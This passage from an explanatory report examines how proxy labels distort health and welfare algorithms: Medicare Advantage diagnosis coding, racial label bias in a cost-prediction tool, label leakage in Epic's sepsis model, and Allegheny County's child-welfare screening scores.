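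Researchers could study the adoption of these tools the way Meyers and colleagues studied the move to corporate practices. They would compare changes at clinics that adopted the tools with changes at clinics that kept writing notes by hand, and check whether treatment rose along with the codes. They would also need to look at severity, because chronic kidney disease has four payment categories, and a tool that moves patients to a more severe one can increase payments without increasing the number of diagnoses.

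### Cutting every score

Since 2010, the law has required CMS to reduce private plans' risk scores to offset their heavier coding. The reduction began at 3.41% and reached 5.9% in 2018, where it remains. The law allows a larger reduction, but CMS has never made one. MedPAC estimates that offsetting the heavier coding in 2026 would require a 9.3% reduction.

A larger uniform cut would still be unfair, because some insurers code much more heavily than others. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans that lost more from the existing cut than they gained from coding. Eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the level in traditional Medicare.

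MedPAC uses three imaginary plans to show how this affects competition. Each serves the same people at a cost of $900 a month. Plans receive part of the difference between their costs and a risk-adjusted ceiling, mainly to spend on extra benefits such as dental care or lower premiums.

| Plan | Quality rating | Risk score | Monthly value of extra benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 stars | 0.97 | $15 |
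| B | 3.5 stars | 1.03 | $52 |
| Z | 5 stars | 0.97 | $49 |

A plan that records more diagnoses than its competitors can offer members more than a plan with the highest quality rating. An insurer that refuses to code heavily may therefore lose members to one that does, much as honest hospitals lost out to those that gamed their waiting times.

### Removing codes that are easy to inflate

Michael Geruso, who co-wrote the 2015 study, argued that paying more for sicker members solves a real problem, but that the formula should give less weight to the diagnoses insurers can most easily manipulate. CMS did something similar with V28, a new payment model it phased in from 2024 to 2026. CMS said in its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2024 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2023) that the changes would make payments less open to discretionary coding.

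The new model gives no extra payment for angina, a type of chest pain that the insurance contracts with the heaviest coding had recorded 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. The model also pays the same for diabetes with and without complications, because private plans had recorded complications far more often. HCC Buddy's *Risk Adjustment Model*, a vendor's guide, shows that the value of diabetes with chronic complications fell 45%, from 0.302 to 0.166. Part of this fall is a change of scale. In 2024 CMS divided scores from the old model by 1.146 and scores from the new one by 1.015, so the effective fall was about 38%.

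MedPAC calculates that in 2024, private plans' scores would have been about 18% too high under the old model and 9% too high under the new one. Scores generally fell most for the plans that coded most heavily, so the change is fairer than a uniform cut. However, insurers no longer receive extra money for members who really do have angina.

The improvement may also shrink as insurers learn which codes still raise payments. The difference in coding grew faster than usual while CMS was introducing an earlier model in 2014 and 2015. MedPAC's projection for 2026 does not explicitly account for such a response.

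### Audits and the 2027 rules

CMS also audits insurers by checking whether medical records support the diagnoses they submitted. Of 90 audits completed from 2011 to 2013, 71 found net overpayments. The health department's inspector general has done similar audits of high-risk diagnoses in at least 30 contracts, and MedPAC says the available results show significant problems with the supporting records. Because the inspector general chose diagnoses that were likely to be wrong, the error rates from those audits can't be applied to all codes.

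Audits have recovered little money. CMS got back just $13.7 million from its audits of 37 contracts for 2007, because it reclaimed payments only for the members whose records it had checked. A 2023 rule let it apply the error rate in a sample to a larger group of members, but a federal court struck down the rule in September 2025 because of how CMS had adopted it. CMS has appealed. It has also expanded its audits from 58 contracts for 2018 to 355 for 2019.

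An audit can catch a diagnosis that the medical record doesn't support, but it can't recover the overpayment in the diabetes example, where every code was correct. To address that problem, MedPAC proposes using two years of diagnoses from both systems, so that a chronic disease still counts if a doctor in traditional Medicare forgets to record it one year. It would also exclude diagnoses found only in assessments, then adjust for any remaining difference.

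For 2027, CMS has adopted a narrower change. It will stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews that the insurer hasn't linked to a record of a medical service, except for members who have switched insurers. It will also exclude diagnoses from audio-only appointments. AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade association, supported limits on unlinked chart reviews but warned that the 2027 proposals as a whole would leave plans with too little money. CMS later dropped a planned update to the payment model. The final rate increase was 2.48%, compared with 0.09% in the proposal (Becker's, *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*).

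Diagnoses from home assessments will still count toward payment in 2027, though CMS says it will consider suggestions to restrict them. Diagnoses from chart reviews linked to a medical service will count too. Insurers may be able to keep some of the newly excluded codes by linking them to an appointment, so the savings will depend on how many they can link.

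## Health-care spending as a measure of medical need

Many hospitals and insurers buy software that predicts what each patient will cost, as Medicare's payment formula does, but they use it to decide which patients need extra care. Cost is the right thing to predict when setting a payment, but it is only a proxy for how much care someone needs.

The extra care comes from high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, more primary-care appointments and better-coordinated treatment. This should keep some of them out of hospital. The programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

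*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. Outside researchers can rarely see how commercial software works, but this team had the product's inputs and scores and the patients' later medical records, and knew which outcome the developer had trained it to predict. The paper didn't name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sells through its subsidiary Optum.

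The records came from primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All the patients had insurance; 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The software used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

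Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked primary-care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
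| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The software predicted costs almost equally well for both groups, so it would have passed an ordinary check for bias. But Black patients were considerably sicker at the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was higher by 5.7 mmHg, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, by 0.6 percentage points.

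The two results are compatible because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose for simplicity that each condition adds $1,800 to a patient's annual cost. A Black patient with five conditions then costs as much as a White patient with four, so even software that predicts costs perfectly gives them the same score.

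Leaving race out of the inputs didn't prevent the problem, because a patient's past claims already reflect how much care that patient received.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Black patients tended to receive lower scores, which is true only when comparing equally ill patients. Overall, Black patients scored slightly higher, averaging the 52nd percentile versus the 50th for White patients. They also cost more ($8,442 versus $7,540 a year) because they had more chronic conditions (1.9 versus 1.2). An analyst who compared only average scores could have concluded that the software slightly favoured Black patients.

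The study can't show exactly why hospitals and insurers spent less on equally ill Black patients. Even insured patients may struggle to get to a clinic, take time off work or find child care. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients in the hospital's records had lower costs for specialists and surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if care often came late.

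This is an example of label bias, a systematic error caused by a difference between the label and the underlying condition, often larger for one group than another. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) contrast it with the error in pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light that passes through the skin. These devices estimate the right quantity, but less accurately for Black patients, so comparing their readings with true oxygen levels reveals the error. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not reveal label bias, because the mistake was choosing to predict costs instead of medical need.

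This did not require anyone to game the measure. It also isn't clearly a case of divergence, since there is no sign that spending once tracked need equally well for both groups and then stopped. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients with the same needs.

### Swapping patients and changing the label

To measure the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing some of the selected patients. They compared White patients above a threshold with Black patients below it. Whenever the White patient was healthier, they gave that patient's place to the Black patient, and they continued until the next two patients in line were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

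These figures cover patients whom the software selected, not those who enrolled, although the paper's abstract describes them as the share of Black patients "receiving additional help". A fair algorithm might not select 46.5% either, because the simulation relied on patients' actual health in the year after the prediction, which no algorithm could know in advance. The simulation also moved only Black patients up, even if a White patient below the threshold was just as sick.

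In a separate experiment to test what a real algorithm could achieve, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

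| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share from 14.1%. That starting share differs from the commercial software's 17.7% because it came from a new cost model that the researchers trained on one hospital's patients.

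Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance notably similar across the three outcomes. This seems to understate the difference slightly, because the patients selected by the chronic-condition model had about 41% more active conditions than those selected by the cost model. The chronic-condition model also selected more Black patients.

### What doctors corrected

The software's score only partly determined who enrolled, so doctors could in principle have noticed that some patients were sicker than their scores suggested. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score but picked them at random, 18.3% would have been Black. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

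If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, the share would have risen to 26.9%. The doctors didn't have that prediction, and enrolment also depended on practical matters, such as which clinic a patient attended. Still, the patients who enrolled had no more chronic conditions than patients chosen at random from those with the same scores. A doctor's review of a score is therefore a weak safeguard if the doctor has no separate estimate of need.

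### The case for predicting cost

The developer had sensible reasons to predict cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the patients who will cost the most may offer the largest savings. Cost data are also easy to get. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has". Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar software. The Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

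But even if a hospital wants only to save money, total cost is a poor label. Care management can save money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, and it increases some other spending, such as primary care and help at home. In the retraining experiment, patients selected by the avoidable-cost model accounted for 21.5% of these avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model and 18.2% for the chronic-condition model. A hospital could therefore have used the chronic-condition model instead of the total-cost model to select much sicker patients, who accounted for almost as much of the avoidable cost.

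None of the three labels measures how much the programme would help a particular patient. Hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but a very sick patient may already be getting everything that nurses and extra appointments can offer. Testing that assumption would require comparing similar patients who did and didn't enrol, ideally by assigning some places at random.

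### Whether counting illnesses is better

Chronic-condition counts are also a flawed proxy. Doctors can't record diabetes in a patient who never comes in, so the barriers that reduce a patient's spending can also reduce the number of recorded illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this in their playbook. They also warn that algorithms that predict new disease from diagnosis codes have a high risk of bias, because the chance of getting a code varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance.

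If doctors miss more illness in Black patients than in White patients, the study's main finding, a gap of 4.8 chronic conditions to 3.8 at the 97th percentile, is an underestimate. An algorithm trained on diagnosed conditions instead of spending would then still select too few Black patients.

A simple count also gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. Hospitals can raise the count by searching for diagnoses, as Medicare Advantage insurers do, even if their patients are no sicker.

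The blood tests, which don't depend on diagnosis codes, also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. But they cover only patients who were tested. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits, so some of their readings may come from times when they were unusually ill, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, the measures have different weaknesses and agree, so only several different errors in the same direction could explain the whole result.

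### When more data makes a score worse

Some hospitals may have no better label than cost. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving the software more information about each patient to compensate can make its predictions of need worse.

Suppose a hospital has many patients with identical medical records, half of whom live near a clinic and half far away. A patient's need here means the cost of the care they ought to receive. The patients nearby use more care, but those far away need slightly more, because they visit less often and so had to be sicker to build up the same record.

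| | Near the clinic | Far from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Spending next year | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Care needed | $9,500 | $10,500 |
| Predicted spending, ignoring distance | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Predicted spending, using distance | $12,000 | $8,000 |

Adding distance makes the predictions of spending perfect. But their error as estimates of need rises from $500 to $2,500 per patient, and they put the wrong group first.

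Among patients who look the same on the predictors already in the model, a new predictor may be correlated with the label but not with the underlying condition, or correlated with the two in opposite directions. In either case, leaving it out gives better predictions of the condition. This simple version of the rule assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the new predictor.

The mathematics also shows that a predictor can do harm when both correlations have the same sign. Let V be the variance that the new predictor adds to the scores of otherwise similar patients, and let C be the covariance between those scores and true need. Then:

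change in average squared error = V − 2C

The error rises if C is zero or negative, and it falls only if C is more than half of V. Suppose, in the example, that the nearby patients needed $10,500 of care and the distant ones $9,500. Using distance would correctly rank the nearby patients as needing more care, but the error would still grow from $500 to $1,500, because living near a clinic affects spending much more than need. Using distance would reduce the error only if the difference in need were more than half the difference in spending.

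When the label differs from the condition only by random noise, extra information generally helps. Problems arise from systematic errors, including those in labels that record an institution's actions, such as arrests.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on artificial patient records that Obermeyer's team had released to protect privacy. They trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. However many places the programme had, the smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients.

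The records only approximate real patients, and the test relies on the same imperfect counts of illness. The larger model also used race, which the commercial software did not, so the test doesn't show how much that software would improve with fewer predictors. But it qualifies the 2021 playbook's advice to focus on the label and not on the inputs, because the choice of inputs can still make a difference when a hospital can't change the label.

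A hospital usually can't check the condition directly because it doesn't observe patients' true need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring true need in a smaller group of patients, or testing how the choice of predictors would change under a range of plausible assumptions.

### The response since 2019

After finishing their study, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predictions of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Part of this large improvement was to be expected, because they judged the new label by the kind of health measure they had added to it.

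UnitedHealth was more defensive in public, telling the Star Tribune that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but it didn't answer the objection that hospitals were using predictions of cost to judge need. The company added that the product also identified gaps in care that doctors and health systems could address. In *Unabashed Bias*, Omar describes this as a call for customers to make sure underserved patients got effective care.

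In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the software wasn't discriminatory or stop using it.

More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate's finance committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. He said that developers continued to sell predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". Optum's *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, an undated product page, advertises forecasts of both "expenditure costs and medical service needs" but doesn't specify the label used for either forecast.

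Obermeyer proposed that public programmes such as Medicare pay for an algorithm only if its developer states exactly what it predicts. Evaluators would test its accuracy on independent data, overall and for protected groups. They wouldn't need to see how the software works, so companies could keep their trade secrets. But the evaluators would also have to compare the scores with patients' medical need. Otherwise, an honestly labelled cost predictor could pass, and a hospital could still use it to choose patients for extra care.

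Regulators have so far relied on broader instructions. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches* reports that CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers to make sure, before using an algorithm, that it doesn't perpetuate or worsen bias. New York issued guidance in July 2024 that requires insurers to test for unfair discrimination, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. The New York guidance covers underwriting and pricing, not decisions about who gets extra care.

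Better labels also depend on access to medical records, since insurance claims show what a patient's care cost but not their blood-sugar readings. Obermeyer told a House hearing in December 2025 that American data had been so hard to get that he ended up doing his research in Sweden (Lucas, 2025, *How Obama, Biden Regulations Slowed Technology Growth in Health Care*).

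## Sepsis alerts and child-welfare scores: predicting what institutions do

Medical spending depends partly on what doctors decide to do, and some algorithms learn from such decisions directly. Developers have trained software to predict sepsis using records of when doctors treated it, and to score children's risk of harm using records of which children an agency removed from home. These records show when an institution acted on a suspected condition, so they omit the cases it missed and include those in which its suspicion was wrong.

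Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients have sepsis. Doctors recognise sepsis in 80 of them and order antibiotics for those 80, and for 40 other patients with milder infections. The hospital records only the 80 recognised cases as sepsis. A simple program then flags everyone with an antibiotic order.

| | Flagged by the program |
|---|---|
| Patients recorded as having sepsis | 80 of 80 |
| Patients recorded as not having sepsis | 40 of 920 |
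| Patients who really have sepsis | 80 of 100 |
| Patients with sepsis whom doctors missed | 0 of 20 |

The program is useless to the doctors because they already suspected an infection in every patient it flags. It still finds every case and raises few false alarms when judged by the hospital's records.

### How Epic's model learned about sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of the people who die in US hospitals have it. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the medical-records software used in many US hospitals, released a model to give earlier warning. Several times an hour, the model uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

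According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to determine which patients in its training data had sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who evaluated the model, said Epic had in effect trained it to find the cases doctors had noticed, when they noticed them, even though doctors sometimes miss sepsis.

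The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor orders them at 2:00, the score jumps in response at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00. An evaluator who compares the score only with those criteria will credit the model with 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor acted first. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer that wouldn't be available when a prediction was needed.

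### Missed cases and false alarms

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. It identified sepsis with public-health surveillance criteria and with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure.

Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

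Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the hospital's threshold, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, and most of those were already getting prompt antibiotics. The model identified 183 who weren't. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of these.

According to MedCity News (2021), Epic objected that the study had left out the fine-tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. Epic also cited a preprint from the University of Colorado's health system, where the model was more accurate than the existing warning score. Singh agreed that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, and said the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and its onset. That is fair, but a hospital that buys a warning system needs the definition that doesn't depend on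 its doctors having already noticed the sepsis.

### Counting only the warnings that came first

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had acted. In 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, they looked for the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

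| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all the patients developed sepsis, the last figure means an early alert was no better than picking a patient at random.

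Label leakage explains only part of the fall, because any model has less information to use early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, patients' characteristics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Perhaps more than half of the decline in Epic's model therefore came from having to predict earlier.

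The method may also slightly understate how well the early scores performed. The researchers took each patient's highest score in the period they were counting. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, whereas patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. If the researchers counted scores up to discharge for patients without sepsis, those patients had many more chances to produce a high one. That could help explain an AUROC below 0.5, but the early alerts still missed four cases in five.

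### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Its label is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still had the first.

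Three evaluations of the second version appeared in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four US health systems that had already started using it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing staff the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also hid the scores from staff, but did not retrain the model on local patients. The last column of the table compares thresholds at which the model caught about 60% of cases.

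| Evaluation | Hospital visits | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The new version was better than the old one at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. When they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is the best evidence that the revised model can do more than repeat what doctors already suspect. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors did, depending on the health system. However, the researchers excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, when the model's scores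 are unreliable.

Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of accuracy before doctors acted, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They set the onset of Sepsis-3 at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic order, so removing the scores that came after cultures and antibiotics removes almost nothing. The more informative test counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while a second measure, which gives more weight to correct alerts, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This may mean that the remaining patients were sicker and harder to tell apart, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from the scores depending on what doctors did.

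False alarms are still common. The AUROCs in the table use one high score to represent a whole stay, but nurses and doctors see scores as they arrive. When Tuttle and colleagues tested how well each hour's score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues' retrained models did better, but staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

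A meta-analysis described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* found an average AUROC of only 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The 2026 results support that reply, so the average shouldn't be used to judge the current version.

### Doctors' decisions in the new label

The second version still learns from doctors' behaviour. Researchers usually infer the suspected infection in Sepsis-3 from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If nobody suspects, tests for or treats a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not having it, both when Epic or a hospital trains the model and when researchers evaluate it. The model's inputs still include medicines and procedures. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover patients who never received treatment.

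Live alerts can make this problem worse. Suppose a patient has failing kidneys but no infection, and an alert prompts the doctor to order a culture and two doses of antibiotics as a precaution. The patient now meets the definition, and the alert counts as a correct prediction. In the four health systems, the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change significantly after they introduced the new model, which suggests this didn't happen often. But the old model had already been sending alerts there, so the earlier rate may include the same error. The silent evaluations avoid this error, and their AUROCs are similar.

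The recorded onset can also be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. The median warning time in the Mass General Brigham evaluation was 3.4 hours. If clinicians treat real patients as they said they would in the survey, many warnings that count as early would arrive after a careful doctor had started treatment. But a doctor on a busy ward may well be slower, because real cases are less clear than written ones.

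Evidence that the alerts help patients is thin and mostly concerns the first version. According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, patients whose doctors received alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

A third study, which Dutta and colleagues discuss, found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. The study used billing codes to identify patients, so more thorough coding could have produced some of the improvement. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die one year, and the next year staff also record 40 milder cases of whom 2 die, the recorded death rate falls from 20% to about 16% even if everyone's care stays the same.

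### Scoring calls about children

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people who suspect child abuse or neglect can call a hotline, and a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. The worker has the caller's account and hundreds of items from public records, far too many to read during a call. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has condensed the records into a risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the score should help most when the call itself is inconclusive, and that county guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when the score is very high.

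The county wants to know whether a child will come to harm, but according to *AI Mismatches* (2025), the tool predicts whether the child will enter foster care within two years. Descriptions of the data sometimes blur this difference. The Allegheny entry in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a catalogue of research data, calls the outcome "future child harm" but gives repeat calls to the hotline as an example measure, though a neighbour may call repeatedly about a child who is not in danger.

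Removal is in some ways a sensible outcome to predict, because it is a serious step that the county records reliably and investigators take only after looking into a case. But it also depends on whether anybody investigated, what the investigator thought of the family, and whether relatives could help.

A hypothetical example shows how past decisions can shape later scores. Two groups of families have equal numbers of children in danger, but the agency has investigated one group twice as often. It picks cases at random within each group and removes every child it finds in danger.

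| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children referred | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Children in serious danger | 100 | 100 |
| Children investigated | 600 | 300 |
| Children removed | 60 | 30 |
| Risk that the software learns | 6% | 3% |

The software estimates that children in group A are at twice the risk of those in group B. If the agency divides its next 900 investigations in proportion to the scores, it will again investigate 600 children in group A and 300 in group B, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. If it starts with the highest scores instead, all 900 investigations will go to group A. The agency will then remove 90 children in group A and none in group B, and software retrained on those records would estimate the risks at 9% and zero.

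The real effect is probably weaker, because call workers don't pick cases at random. A caller who describes a badly injured child will usually prompt an investigation whatever the score. A child whose first referral leads nowhere may also be referred again and removed later. The Allegheny data in the catalogue run only to April 2016, before the tool came into use, so a model trained on them could learn from earlier decisions but not from the effects of its own scores. It could learn from those effects if the county retrains it on data from later years.

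### Criticism of the Allegheny tool

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) recounts Virginia Eubanks's argument, in her book *Automating Inequality*, that such tools draw too heavily on data about poor people. The county's records cover public mental-health, drug and alcohol services, so they include a parent treated at a public clinic but may omit one who pays a private therapist for the same treatment.

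Gerchick and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Devil is in the Details* that choices that look technical, such as which outcome to predict and which records to use, are policy decisions. They object in particular to records that families can't escape, since an old contact with a public agency can keep raising a score after the family's life has changed. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) makes the related point that the models calculate risk from what happened in earlier cases, not from a family's own circumstances. Any statistical prediction does this, so the objection matters mainly where the earlier decisions were biased or where workers give the score too much weight.

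Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied how the workers used the scores, drawing on interviews and four years of decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and White children it investigated would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. In interviews, they described looking at the whole situation and adjusting for factors the algorithm couldn't include. The 20% is hypothetical, because the county never let the score decide alone, but the result suggests that the workers acted as a check on the tool.

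By contrast, the doctors in the Obermeyer study hardly corrected the label bias in scores based on spending. Call workers probably differ because they have separate information, having just spoken to someone who is worried about the child. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also found that workers were less likely to follow the Allegheny tool's scores when the tool displayed wrong ones. They did this even though, according to research that *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* summarises, the county told them little about how the tool worked, and they made a game of guessing the score to learn what affected it.

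It is hard to say whether the workers' overrides were right, because investigating itself makes a child's removal more likely. A high score will therefore seem correct if the worker investigates and mistaken if the worker does not.

### The developers' reply

The developers and the county took several steps to answer such criticism. Two outside researchers wrote an ethical analysis before the launch, and the county later commissioned an independent evaluation of the tool's effects. The developers' most important reply was to compare the scores with something the agency doesn't control.

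*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) linked the county's referrals from 2010 to 2016 to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. Children in the top 5% of scores had more hospital visits for injuries than children in the bottom 50%. According to *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*, an announcement from the developers' university, AUT, the high-scoring children's risk was considerably higher for injuries in general, for abuse and for self-harm. If the score reflected only the agency's habits, these children should have been no more likely than others to be treated at the hospital for injuries.

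This is good evidence that the score predicts both harm to children and what the agency does, because a caseworker's low opinion of the parents doesn't cause a child to break an arm. If removing children protected some of them from injury, that would have weakened the measured link between score and injury, so the true link between score and danger may be stronger than it looked.

The comparison doesn't rule out that the score partly measures poverty. Poor families live with more hazards and may rely more on emergency departments, so such a score would also predict injuries. The contrast between the top 5% and the bottom half doesn't show how well the score ranks the children in between, who are the hardest for a call worker to judge. It also doesn't show whether Black and White children with the same score face the same danger. Researchers would have to compare the two groups' injury rates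 at each score, as Obermeyer's team compared illness.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom helped develop the score, found in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that racial disparities narrowed when workers had the score. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding, because a score that would widen the gap if the county followed it blindly can still narrow it if workers' judgments were more biased before they had the score.

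The county appears to have kept the tool, which *AI Mismatches* described in 2025 as one of two systems the county had put into practice. The other, Hello Baby, helps the county offer early support to families. A mistakenly high score from Hello Baby is likely to lead to an unnecessary offer of help, while one from the screening tool can lead to an investigation.

### A randomised trial

Predicting harm is different from preventing it, as CAST showed with extra heartbeats. A score could identify every child who will be injured and still do no good if investigations don't protect them. In *Better Together* (2025), Grimon and Mills tested the effect of a child-welfare algorithm at a different agency by randomly varying whether the teams that decide which referrals to investigate could see its scores.

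Child injuries fell by 29% when workers had access to the scores, and the agency surveilled Black children less. Because the researchers counted injuries in hospital data, the result doesn't depend on whether the algorithm's label was good. It is much stronger evidence than a correlation between scores and injuries, but it comes from one agency, and the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

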